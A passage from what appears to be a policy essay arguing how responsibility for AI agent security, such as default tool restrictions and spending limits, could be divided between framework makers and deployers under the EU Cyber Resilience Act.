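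OpenAI knows how agents fail, but only the shop using one knows what its tools do, how large a refund it can afford, and who is available to approve one. The shop may never have heard of prompt injection, however.

It makes sense to divide the duty between framework makers and deployers. Framework makers could be responsible for protections that hardly depend on the task, much as browser makers were for the cookie default. They could also block each tool until the developer states whether it can change data or spend money. Deployers would be responsible for making that statement accurately and setting limits that fit their business. The CRA already splits responsibility similarly by requiring a manufacturer that sells a component to give the companies that build on it the information they need to comply.

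Under current law, this division fails for in-house agents built on free frameworks, because the framework's steward doesn't have to provide secure defaults and the CRA doesn't require the shop to add them. Extending the secure-by-default rule to every free framework would fix this, but it would also apply to the volunteers whom the EU deliberately exempted. A narrower option is to apply the rule to any framework that a large company maintains, whether or not the company makes money from it. That would cover most of the popular frameworks, and most small shops would only have to install the next version.
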